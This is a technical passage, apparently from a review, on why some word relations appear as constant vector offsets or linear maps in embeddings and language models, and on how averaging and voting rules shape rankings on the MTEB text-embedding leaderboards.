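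- Noun plurals worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as search : searches worked only with the token matrix.
- Adverbs, comparatives and superlatives did no better with either matrix than with the sum over all the model's heads.

This answers the objection about trained classifiers fairly well, because the matrices come from the model's own weights and the researchers fitted nothing to the analogies. But the accuracies are not comparable with those for word2vec. The candidate answers were limited to words in the category being tested, which makes the search much easier. On the other hand, the researchers evidently allowed the question words as answers, since many of the errors were question words.

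Feucht and colleagues did not expect the category of opposites to work, because if the same offset v led from "possible" to "impossible" and back again, v would equal −v and so be zero. This argument applies well to antonyms such as "up" and "down", where either word can come first. It is less convincing for the Google questions, where the prefixed word comes second, so a constant offset for adding "un-" is at least possible.

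### Which relations a linear map can decode

An offset only moves a vector. A matrix can also rotate it, stretch it and discard parts of it. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether such a map could reproduce the way a language model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an object, such as the trumpet. If s is the subject's vector at a middle layer and o the final vector from which the model reads off its next token, the approximation is

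o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W contains the derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples. The vector b is a constant for the relation, and β is a scaling factor. Adding a constant offset is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged. The derivatives come from the model, so this method also requires no classifier training.

Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. They tested only facts that the model, GPT-J, had answered correctly, so a low score cannot mean that the model lacks the fact.

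For 48 per cent of the 47 relations, the map reproduced the answers for most subjects. But no linear method exceeded 6 per cent on the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J produced the correct name for dozens of them. The constant offset did worse than the full map on all four groups of relations.

Their experiment with misleading prompts shows the opposite case, where the output is wrong but the information is present. One prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was true only 2 per cent of the time, while the linear map, applied to the subject's vector, gave the true answer 54 per cent of the time.

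Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, on 28 relations. The table shows nine of them and the average number of subjects that share an answer.

| Relation | Faithfulness (%) | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person and sport | 95 | 63.6 |
| Person and native language | 92 | 30.6 |
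| Country and capital | 88 | 1.0 |
| Person and occupation | 71 | 26.5 |
| Person and university | 59 | 1.3 |
| Company and headquarters | 54 | 4.1 |
| Country and currency | 40 | 1.3 |
| Person and father | 7 | 1.0 |
| Company and chief executive | 5 | 1.0 |

Accuracy is much higher for capitals than for currencies, as it was with word2vec on the Google test, though the figure for capitals is based on fewer than ten countries. Sports are easy partly because there are few to choose from, but this is not true of capitals, so the number of possible answers does not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

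Some of the scores are misleading because only the first token counts. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to the university question began with "University", which the map can match without identifying the institution. Two relations, for the years American presidents were born and elected, at first scored 100 per cent because the model and the map both produced a blank space. After a correction, they scored 74 and 79 per cent.

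Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral phrase "X is known for", used the model's derivatives to calculate which words it associated with the subject, and noted how highly the model's answer to the original question ranked among them. This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across the 28 relations, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. So a linear map works best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. For parents and chief executives, however, the ranking predicted much higher faithfulness than the linear map achieved.

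They also tested the parts of the maps separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city. The complete map for capitals got 12 right. Combining its constant b with the matrix part of the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The constant therefore largely determines which kind of city the map returns, and the matrix part supplies what is specific to the country. These roles resemble those of word class and closeness to c in LRCos.

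Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar view by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 70 per cent on a relation other than their own. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation and with a university degree overlap because both extract gender. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives because "strong" and "strongest" start with the same letter. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", rather than individual relations.

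They also compare the maps with always guessing the most common answer, a control missing from the LRCos study. On 79 relations, maps trained on the correct answers got 42 per cent of unseen pairs right, while always guessing the most common answer would have got 30 per cent.

On BATS, the constant matters much less for word-form relations than for facts and dictionary relations. When Xia and Kalita added it to their matrix, the match with GPT-J's answers rose by 5 points on word forms, to 95 per cent, and by 21 points on the others, to 61 per cent. Word forms depend mainly on the matrix, while the others also need a shift towards the right kind of answer.

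The high score for word forms should be read with some caution, again because of first-token scoring. For nouns formed from adjectives with -ness, the matrix's top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases and only a stem in 35. The result for plurals is much more convincing, with 42 full forms and no stems.

Even these maps can miss information that a trained probe finds. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict how a model would classify a sentence from only the model's vector for that sentence. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled vectors, pairing each sentence with another sentence's vector. The table shows how well each method matched the answers of Google's Gemma-2-2B, measured by F1 score (maximum 1).

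| Property of the sentence | Trained probe | Map from derivatives | Probe on shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The two methods agree on truthfulness. For tense, the map from derivatives would suggest that the model has little linear information, but the probe detects a great deal, and the control shows that the probe could not have done so by itself. The comparison is not entirely even, because the methods needed different prompts and the probe for tense was trained on about 8,000 sentences. It also covers only properties with two or three possible answers. It is an open question whether a trained probe could recover a person's father or a company's chief executive, where there are hundreds of possible answers.

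## Why some relations become constant offsets and others do not

Adding one fixed vector works well for capitals but badly for antonyms, or for companies and their chief executives. This is partly because of algebra, which prevents some relations from having the same offset for every word pair, however good the vectors are. It also depends on how the difference between two words shows up in text, which researchers have tried to describe with several theories.

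### Three limits on an exact offset

Suppose that a relation corresponds exactly to one offset r, so that a + r = b for every pair a : b.

Different causes can have the same effect. If injury and disease both cause pain, then

injury + r = pain and disease + r = pain,

and subtracting r gives injury = disease. The two causes would need identical vectors. By the same argument Houston would be identical to Dallas, because both are in Texas. The problem also arises in reverse. If an explosion causes both damage and shock, "damage" and "shock" must coincide.

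A symmetric relation holds in both orders, so a constant offset r would have to equal −r, as Feucht and colleagues argue for opposites. The offset would then be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. This is roughly true of synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", but it would also make "up" identical to "down". Antonyms can still have a nonzero constant offset if the word list fixes their order, for example by always putting the favourable word first, as in clean : dirty and happy : sad.

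Some relations form chains. If lightning causes fire and fire causes smoke, then

fire = lightning + r and smoke = lightning + 2r.

If the same offset r leads from each word in a chain to the next, the words must lie at equal intervals along a straight line. The word2vec experiments rescaled every vector to length 1, which puts all the words on a sphere. A straight line meets a sphere at two points at most, so after rescaling, no chain of three different words can have one exact offset. If the relation also holds across two steps, as it does when lightning counts as a cause of smoke, the offset has to equal both r and 2r, so it must be zero even without rescaling. This also rules out an exact offset for "kind of", since a turtleneck is a sweater, a sweater is clothing and a turtleneck is also clothing.

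Plurals and capitals largely avoid all three problems. A noun normally has one plural and a country one capital, and neither relation is symmetric or forms chains. Each relation could therefore have an exact offset, although nothing so far shows that either does.

### How nearest-word search relaxes the limits

The offset method succeeds when its result is closer to the correct answer than to any other candidate, even if it does not match the answer exactly. Suppose that the cities of Texas all lie within a distance δ of their average position, and that r is the offset from that average to "Texas". Adding r to any of these cities then gives a point within δ of "Texas". If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, the method picks "Texas" as long as every other candidate is more than 2δ from it. Cities in the same state can therefore have different vectors, provided they are close together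 compared with the gaps between candidate answers.

Going from state to city is harder, because "Texas" minus r is a single point and only one city can be nearest to it. This probably contributed to the drop in accuracy that Linzen found after reversing the city questions.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) defines an analogy as a transformation that can be undone. Strictly, that excludes cities and states, because Texas does not lead back to one particular city. Yet the search, using the paper's skip-gram vectors, found the right answer to 74.4 per cent of the Google questions in that category, so it can often work even when a relation does not strictly fit the definition.

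For a symmetric relation, an offset of zero would make the search return the nearest neighbour of c, which may well be a synonym or an antonym. The offset from a real example pair is not zero and would mostly add noise, which may be why the offset method did worse than plain nearest neighbours in Finley and colleagues' results for opposite directions.

The search helps with causes only if the causes of an effect have similar vectors. Injury and disease probably do, but onions and grief have little in common except that both cause tears.

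### What an offset measures

The theories start from a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a neighbouring word c,

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ],

where p(w, c) is the probability of finding the two together and p(w) p(c) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. PMI is zero when they meet as often as chance predicts. It is about 1.6, using natural logarithms, when they meet five times as often. Levy and Goldberg built their "explicit" vectors from these values.

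In another paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved a link between PMI and word2vec, which Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, take as their starting point. Skip-gram with negative sampling reaches its optimum when

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

for every word and neighbour. Here v and u are skip-gram's two sets of vectors, for given words and for neighbours, and k is the number of random words drawn for each true neighbour. Training thus approximately factorises the table of PMI values, meaning that it expresses a huge table as the product of two much narrower ones. The match is only approximate, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary.

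Subtracting this equation for a from the one for b removes log k:

(v(b) − v(a)) · u(c) = PMI(b, c) − PMI(a, c) = log [ p(c | b) / p(c | a) ].

An offset therefore measures how much more often each neighbour occurs near b than near a. Two word pairs have the same offset if these ratios are the same for every word in the vocabulary. For example, if "her" is ten times as common near "woman" as near "man", it must also be ten times as common near "queen" as near "king" for the two pairs to have the same offset. Pennington and colleagues suggested this condition for GloVe, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved it for skip-gram, assuming the factorisation is exact.

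They also derived a simpler check. Under some further assumptions, the distance between the vectors of x and y depends only on the sum PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). Pairs with a common offset are equally far apart, so this sum must be the same for all of them. Across the 14 Google categories, accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the variance of the sum. Six of the categories show the pattern:

| Category | Variance of the sum | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy (%) |
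|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4 |
| Plural nouns | 0.59 | 342.5 | 87.7 |
| Past tense | 1.02 | 444 | 65.1 |
| Adjective to adverb | 1.99 | 46 | 50.0 |
| US cities and states | 2.98 | 4,483 | 74.4 |
| Currencies | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2 |

The correlation supports the theory, but frequency explains the scores equally well. Across all 14 categories, accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.71 with the variance and 0.71 with the median number of co-occurrences. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves attribute the failure on currencies to rarity, since a country and its currency typically occur together only 19 times in the corpus. Countries can also share a currency, just as cities can share a state.

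### The paraphrase account

The condition on ratios states what a constant offset requires, but doesn't explain why real relations would meet it. Allen and Hospedales tried to explain this by defining a paraphrase. One set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to appear around both. For example, "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal" together. For the analogy man : king :: woman : queen, passages containing both "woman" and "king" should have the same surrounding words as passages containing both "man" and "queen".

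To see how this leads to an offset, suppose that two words x and y occur independently of each other, both in general and near any given neighbour c. Then

log [ p(c | x, y) / p(c) ] = PMI(x, c) + PMI(y, c).

If the two sets have the same surroundings, the vectors for woman and king must have the same sum as the vectors for man and queen. Rearranging gives the usual formula, queen = king − man + woman.

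Real words are not independent, so Allen and Hospedales add correction terms. The paraphrase error measures how much the contexts of the two sets of words differ. The dependence errors measure how far the words within each set are from being independent. These errors have opposite signs for the two sets, so they may partly cancel. With all the corrections included, the equation holds for any four words, even a nonsensical analogy. For the equation to explain why analogies work, the errors must be small for good analogies and larger for bad ones.

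In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) measured the errors. They trained word2vec on a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia with a context window of five words. Only 16 per cent of the word sets that the BATS analogies require, such as king and woman, occurred together within the window, so the errors are undefined for the rest.

For each set that did occur, they ranked 100 million possible word pairs by how closely each pair paraphrased it. The correct pair should have been near the top, but its average rank was about 727,000 in the best category and 52 million in the worst.

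Paraphrase errors also match accuracy poorly. Averaging the published category figures by type of relation gives an error of 114 for derivational relations, 132 for inflectional, 174 for encyclopedic and 211 for lexicographic. Lexicographic relations have the largest errors, as the account would predict, but derivational relations have the smallest despite their low accuracy on BATS.

Word2vec, trained on the same small sample with the same window, performed about as well on BATS as Fournier and Dunbar expected. Its success cannot depend on word combinations that it never encountered, so Allen and Hospedales's account does not explain it. The result does not refute their algebra, which assumes a corpus and window large enough for all the necessary combinations to occur.

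### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a model that represents each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. In the model, two words occur together more often when their attributes agree, and each attribute affects this independently of the others. The model does not require "king" and "woman" to occur together.

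In the simplest version, agreement on attribute k multiplies the chance frequency of a pair by 1 + sₖ and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − sₖ, where the strength sₖ lies between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = Σₖ log(1 ± sₖ),

with a plus sign for each attribute on which words i and j agree and a minus sign for each on which they differ.

Suppose that royalty has a strength of 0.5. "King" and "man" have the same gender, so subtracting one from the other cancels the gender terms. The difference in PMI is log(1.5 / 0.5), or 1.10, for any royal neighbour and −1.10 for any other neighbour. "Queen" minus "woman" gives the same values, so the two offsets are identical.

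In the model, such analogies hold exactly for vectors built from the PMI table, however strong or weak the attributes are, as long as the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes. Without the logarithm in PMI, the effects of the attributes multiply instead of adding, and analogies are nearly perfect only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few dimensions. When the researchers tested both kinds of vectors on the Google questions, using Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the vectors built with logarithms were more accurate, as the model predicts.

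As word vectors get longer, they encode stronger attributes before weaker ones. In an example from Korchinski and colleagues, two numbers per word are enough to separate "king" from "man", but "man" and "woman" have the same vector until a third number is added. This could explain why Gladkova and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at different vector lengths for different relations, although Korchinski and colleagues did not test BATS.

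The model assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, which is false. But in a simulation with twelve attributes, the researchers kept only 15 per cent of the words and added random noise, and the analogies still worked very well. They also deleted the direct co-occurrences of related pairs, such as "king" and "queen", from the Wikipedia table, and accuracy barely fell. This fits the model, in which an offset depends on how two words co-occur with the entire vocabulary, so the deletion removes only a tiny part of that information.

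These tests support the general picture but do not explain the differences between relations. Without noise, the model solves every analogy perfectly, so hard relations must involve weak attributes, noisy data or attributes that do not act independently. The paper does not measure which of these applies to each category. It lists ambiguous words and hierarchies among the model's omissions. The Google questions do not include cause-and-effect relations.

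### Months, years and kinds of animal

Later papers extend the approach to relations that do not fit yes-or-no attributes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) consider attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and the researchers prove that this arranges the months in a circle.

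On a circle of twelve months, the step to the next month turns by 30 degrees each time. The step from January to February is at right angles to the one from April to May and opposite to the one from July to August, so no single offset can represent "next month". The argument about chains leads to the same conclusion, because twelve steps by a constant offset r would have to return to the starting point, which means 12r = 0 and so r = 0. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found a median angle of 31 degrees between successive months in vectors derived from Wikipedia text, close to the 30 degrees predicted.

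Years form an open curve, so the step from one year to the next should be similar for nearby years but less so for distant ones. The linear maps tested on language models can rotate a vector, so they might represent "next month", which a constant offset cannot do.

Hierarchies produce a different arrangement. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that two words occur together less often when more steps separate them in WordNet's tree of "kind of" relations. Their theory predicts that the main directions in the vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Word2vec vectors matched this pattern much better than shuffled vectors did.

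Nava and Wyart did not calculate how parallel the "kind of" offsets are, but it follows from their model. In its idealised form, the dot product of two word vectors is proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the number of steps between the words. For two general terms d steps apart, each with a more specific term one step below it, the cosine between the offsets is

e^(−βd) (1 − e^(−β)) / 2.

With the value fitted for organisms, β = 1.235, the offsets for animal : bird and animal : fish, which share a general term, have a cosine of 0.35. The cosine between the offsets for animal : bird and plant : tree is only 0.03. For comparison, inflectional pairs in word2vec averaged 0.295. Under the model, offsets are therefore fairly parallel within one branch and almost unrelated across branches, which would help explain the very low scores on hypernyms.

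### Plurals, capitals and causes

None of these papers directly compares plurals, capitals and causes, so the predictions here are inferences from their models.

A singular noun and its plural differ in one attribute, number, and usually share the rest. Words like "many" and "these" appear more often with the plural of almost any noun than with the singular. The attribute model therefore predicts short, consistent offsets, and inflectional pairs do tend to be close together and have high pairing consistency. A derivation such as life : lifeless changes both the part of speech and the meaning. If the change in meaning varies from word to word, the offsets will be less regular.

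A country and its capital share a location but are different kinds of place. Karkada and colleagues show that location affects word vectors much as the time of year does. If location and kind of place independently affect which words appear nearby, subtracting the country's vector from the capital's cancels location and leaves a constant offset. Associations specific to one city, such as Paris with fashion, would make the offset vary, and a pairing consistency score for capitals alone would measure how much.

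The cause-effect relation fits the attribute model poorly. Fire is an effect of lightning and a cause of smoke, so being a cause is not a fixed property of the word "fire" that could influence all its neighbours. Different causes can also share an effect, one cause can have several effects, and causes form chains, so two of the three algebraic limits apply to this relation.

*Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, by Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), describes such a relation by separating what two related words have in common from what changes between them, which can differ from pair to pair. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) adds that when almost any change is possible, only the common part remains fixed. For causal relations, this would mean that the vectors show that "lightning" and "fire" are related, but not which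 causes the other.

However, having many possible answers does not by itself make a relation hard. A farmer uses many tools and a tool has many users, yet relations like farmer : tractor had the most consistent offsets of the ten semantic classes, probably because the pairs always go from a person to an object, which gives the offsets something in common. Causal pairs vary more. Injury : pain goes from an event to a feeling, while lightning : fire goes from one physical event to another.

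On this reasoning, causal relations as a whole should have moderately consistent offsets, and narrower groups, such as events and the feelings they produce, should have more consistent ones. Causal relations did rank near the middle in the 2013 rankings, but that result was already known, so it is not an independent test. A better test would compare the pairing consistency of event-to-feeling pairs with that of mixed causal pairs, after matching the two groups for word frequency and for the closeness of the two words in each pair.

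## Averages in current text-embedding benchmarks

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole sentence or passage instead of a single word. A search program can use such vectors to find the passages closest to a query, and a classifier can use them to sort reviews or news stories. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Neither version has analogy questions, but both share with analogy tests the problem of averaging over unlike categories.

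### Nine types of task

A task in these benchmarks consists of a dataset and a measure of success. The table shows how many tasks of each type are in the original English benchmark and in the main multilingual one.

| Type | What the vectors have to do | English, 2022 | Multilingual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | help a simple classifier label texts | 12 | 43 |
| Retrieval | find the documents relevant to a query | 15 | 18 |
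| Clustering | group texts by subject | 11 | 16 |
| Sentence similarity | match human ratings of similarity | 10 | 16 |
| Bitext mining | match sentences with their translations | – | 13 |
| Pair classification | detect duplicates and paraphrases | 3 | 11 |
| Reranking | put a short list of texts in order of relevance | 4 | 6 |
| Multilabel classification | give a text several labels | – | 5 |
| Instruction reranking | reorder results to follow an instruction | – | 3 |
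| Summarisation | score machine-written summaries | 1 | – |
| Total | | 56 | 131 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues' table lists 132 multilingual tasks, 17 of them for clustering, but the averages on the public leaderboard are consistent with the counts given here.

The measures also differ. Classification uses accuracy, sentence similarity uses a rank correlation with human ratings, and retrieval uses a score that depends on how high the relevant documents rank. The score expected from chance varies too. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark of 22 tasks, includes a baseline of random vectors. The baseline's mean score of 0.18 combines the different chance levels of several types of task.

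### Two means and a vote

Two of the leaderboard's three summary figures are means. The task mean gives each of the 131 tasks equal weight. The type mean gives each of the nine task types equal weight, like the category-weighted average for analogy questions. Classification tasks carry 33 per cent of the weight in the task mean but 11 per cent in the type mean, while the three instruction-reranking tasks rise from 2 per cent to 11 per cent.

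The third figure is a Borda count, a voting rule in which each task ranks all the models. If there are M models and model i comes in place rᵢₜ on task t, its total is

Bᵢ = Σₜ (M − rᵢₜ),

so the best model on a task gets M − 1 votes and the worst gets none. Some versions give every model one extra vote per task, which doesn't change the order.

The official ranking used the Borda count as of late 2025, according to *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025). Developers still often quote a mean. For example, Google's October 2026 model card for EmbeddingGemma 2 gives a multilingual task mean of 61.36, according to CodeSOTA's *MTEB evidence for choosing embeddings* (2026).

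### Two models that change places

Babakhin and colleagues listed the leaderboard's top ten models as of 21 October 2025. Two of them, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and the much smaller multilingual-e5-large-instruct (GTE and E5 below), rank in a different order depending on which kind of mean is used.

| Type | Tasks | GTE | E5 | E5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 13 | 73.92 | 80.13 | +6.21 |
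| Classification | 43 | 61.55 | 64.94 | +3.39 |
| Sentence similarity | 16 | 73.98 | 76.81 | +2.83 |
| Clustering | 16 | 52.77 | 50.75 | −2.02 |
| Multilabel classification | 5 | 25.48 | 22.91 | −2.57 |
| Reranking | 6 | 65.55 | 62.61 | −2.94 |
| Retrieval | 18 | 60.08 | 57.12 | −2.96 |
| Pair classification | 11 | 85.13 | 80.86 | −4.27 |
| Instruction reranking | 3 | 4.94 | −0.40 | −5.34 |
| **Task mean** | 131 | **62.51** | **63.22** | **+0.71** |
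| **Type mean** | | **55.93** | **55.08** | **−0.85** |

E5 leads on three task types and GTE on the other six. E5's three types contain 72 of the 131 tasks, so E5 has the higher task mean, but they make up only a third of the type mean, which is higher for GTE. The Borda count also ranks GTE above E5, in sixth and eighth place.

More than two thirds of GTE's lead on the type mean comes from instruction reranking, which has only three tasks. Enevoldsen and colleagues had left that type out of their type mean because few models supported it. E5's type mean was 62.1 in their paper and 55.08 on the later leaderboard, while its task mean was 63.2 both times. The type mean fell mainly because the leaderboard included instruction reranking as a ninth type, on which E5 scores about zero, and gave it the same weight as classification. Adding a cause-and-effect category to the Google test had a similar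 effect in the invented example.

### Votes depend on the other models

The Borda count also changes the order at the top of the same leaderboard.

| Model | Borda votes | Task mean | Type mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 39,573 | 69.46 | 61.09 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 39,368 | 68.37 | 59.59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39,364 | 70.58 | 61.69 |

The Qwen model has the highest score on both means but comes third in the Borda count. Babakhin and colleagues, who developed the Nemotron model at NVIDIA, argue that a few very high scores can inflate a mean, whereas the Borda count rewards consistent performance. The scores by type give little support to that explanation here, because Qwen is ahead of Nemotron on five types, which contain 104 of the 131 tasks. An average within a type could still hide a few exceptional results. Nemotron's lead of 209 votes is about 1.6 places per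 task, in a field of more than 300 models.

There is a good argument for ranking systems by vote when the measures are so different, because a vote does not require a point of accuracy to be worth the same as a point of rank correlation. In *Vote’n’Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues argue that ranking systems by their mean score may have created an illusion of progress, and they propose voting rules from social choice theory instead.

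But votes don't reflect the size of the differences between models. On a given task, a model that leads several others by half a point can gain more places than one that leads a single model by ten points. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' comparison of twelve models, multilingual-mpnet-base received 830 votes and multilingual-e5-small received 784, although multilingual-e5-small's mean across tasks was 3.5 points higher.

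A model's rank can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose X beats Y on two tasks and loses to it on a third. If they are the only models, X wins by two votes to one. If two more models are added that score below both on the first two tasks but between Y and X on the third, Y wins by 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 votes to X's 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, although neither model's scores have changed.

Something similar seems to have happened on the leaderboard. In October, Gemini was four votes ahead of Qwen. In a November 2025 table published with the new model KaLM-Embedding, Qwen was ahead, although neither model's mean had changed. Qwen had the higher average on eight of the nine types both times.

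### Similar averages, different strengths

In their first results, Muennighoff and colleagues found that no model was best on all seven types of English task and that results varied even more between individual datasets. ST5-XXL had the highest task mean, 59.51, but came eleventh of 31 models on retrieval.

The closest comparison for ST5 is GTR-XXL, because both models use the same part of Google's T5 language model and differ only in their fine-tuning data, which favoured sentence similarity for ST5 and retrieval for GTR.

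| Model | Task mean | Classification | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5-XXL | 59.51 | 73.42 | 42.24 | 82.63 |
| GTR-XXL | 58.97 | 67.41 | 48.48 | 78.38 |

The two models' averages differ by only half a point, but the model with the higher average scores about six points higher on classification and about six points lower on retrieval. Someone building a search engine would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the average.

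A model's score on sentence similarity also can't substitute for its scores on other tasks. The benchmark included GloVe, which represents a text by the average of its word vectors. OpenAI's Ada Similarity model scored higher than GloVe on sentence similarity (78.60 to 61.85) but lower on retrieval (18.36 to 21.62). OpenAI offered a separate model for search, so Ada Similarity was not intended for retrieval.

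Average scores in current benchmarks still hide differences between types of task. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares dedicated embedding models with general language models on 37 tasks of five types. The embedding model Jina-v5-Nano and the language model Qwen3.6-27B both score 73.9 overall, but the language model is 15 points ahead on retrieval (62.4 to 47.4) and the embedding model is almost seven ahead on clustering (60.4 to 53.6). The overall score gives each type equal weight. Weighting the types by number of tasks would put Jina-v5-Nano ahead by about one point.

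### Choosing the tasks

A benchmark's makers influence the average whenever they add or remove a task, so Enevoldsen and colleagues used a fixed procedure to choose the multilingual tasks. They first excluded machine translations, datasets with unclear licences and highly specialised subjects, which left 343 tasks. They then used linear regression to predict a model's score on each task from its scores on the others. They removed the most predictable task because it was the most redundant, and repeated the process until the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was below 0.8 for every remaining task.

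This reduces double counting but doesn't balance the types. The procedure kept a task if removing it would have left a language with no task of that type, and many less widely used languages appear mainly in classification and bitext mining. That probably helps explain why 43 classification tasks remained.

In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They grouped datasets if models' scores on them correlated above 0.9, then drew one dataset at random from each group. Five of the nine English clustering datasets belonged to one group, so a simple average gives that group more than half the weight. The two capital categories in the Google test caused similar double counting.

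The researchers ranked the models using fifteen combinations of ranking and weighting rules and compared the results with the leaderboard. The correlations were 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, but fell as low as 0.50 for retrieval and sentence similarity and 0.45 for English clustering. Across all task types, only Nemotron was consistently among the strongest models in all five languages. The analysis covers only open models that had not trained on the relevant datasets, and many combinations of language and task type had too few datasets to test the effect of changing which ones were included.

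Training on benchmark data can distort an average too. The second English version of MTEB leaves out two popular training datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Its rankings correlate at 0.90 with the first version's, but some small English models scored noticeably worse on it. Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is because those models had trained on the two datasets.

*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a "zero-shot score", the share of a benchmark's datasets on which a model did not train:

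z = 1 − n(train) / n(total).

At first the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100 per cent or with unknown training data. This hid some strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data, while models with undisclosed data remained visible. The score also shows only whether a model was trained on a dataset, not how much it gained from it. *Introducing RTEB* therefore presents a newer retrieval benchmark that combines public datasets with private ones that only the maintainers can run. A model that does much worse on the private datasets may have been tuned to the public ones, but the private datasets could also be harder.

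### When a single score is enough

A single score lets readers quickly compare hundreds of models, and someone who needs one model for many purposes cannot easily weigh 131 results. Averaging also reduces noise. If each task measures a common ability plus something specific to that task, the task-specific parts tend to cancel out.

Suppose that all scores are on a common scale with equal spread, and that any two tasks have the same correlation ρ across models. The average of K tasks then correlates with the average of K other tasks of the same kind at

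Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

If scores on any two tasks correlate at ρ = 0.5, the averages of two separate sets of ten tasks correlate at 0.91. A general average can therefore predict results on a new task better than any single existing task can.

A reliable average may still be a poor guide to individual tasks. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the average and any one of its tasks is

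√[(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K].

If the correlation between tasks is ρ = 0.1, the average over 131 tasks has a reliability of 0.94 but correlates at only 0.33 with a given task. If ρ = 0.8, the correlation with a given task is 0.90. Having many tasks can make an average stable, but the average is informative about each task only if the tasks correlate strongly with one another. The correlations should also be fairly even. If tasks form separate groups, with high correlations within groups and low ones between them, the average mainly reflects the groups with the most tasks.

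We can test this condition by measuring how scores on different tasks correlate. Across 93 models, *MTEB-BR* found the strongest correlations among retrieval and reranking tasks, including 0.97 for two tasks that evidently share source material. Clustering tasks correlated least with the rest. Combining retrieval and reranking into a single score would therefore lose little information, but adding clustering to it would lose more.

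The answer also depends on which models are included. Muennighoff and colleagues found that larger models generally did better, and differences in size can make all the tasks appear to measure one ability. Retrieval and sentence similarity have a rank correlation of 0.41 across the 31 models in their English results, but −0.65 among the ten models with the highest task means. Selecting models by their average exaggerates this reversal, since a model that is weak on one type of task must be strong on another to reach the top ten. Most of the ten also belong to three families, including ST5 and GTR.

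For the ten multilingual models of October 2025, the same calculation gives 0.71, so either the leading models had become more alike in this respect or the newer tasks have more in common. Retrieval and bitext mining correlate at only 0.50 in the same group. Ten models are too few for precise figures, but leaderboard users are most likely to choose among them. A high correlation across all models would not show that the average can distinguish between these ten.
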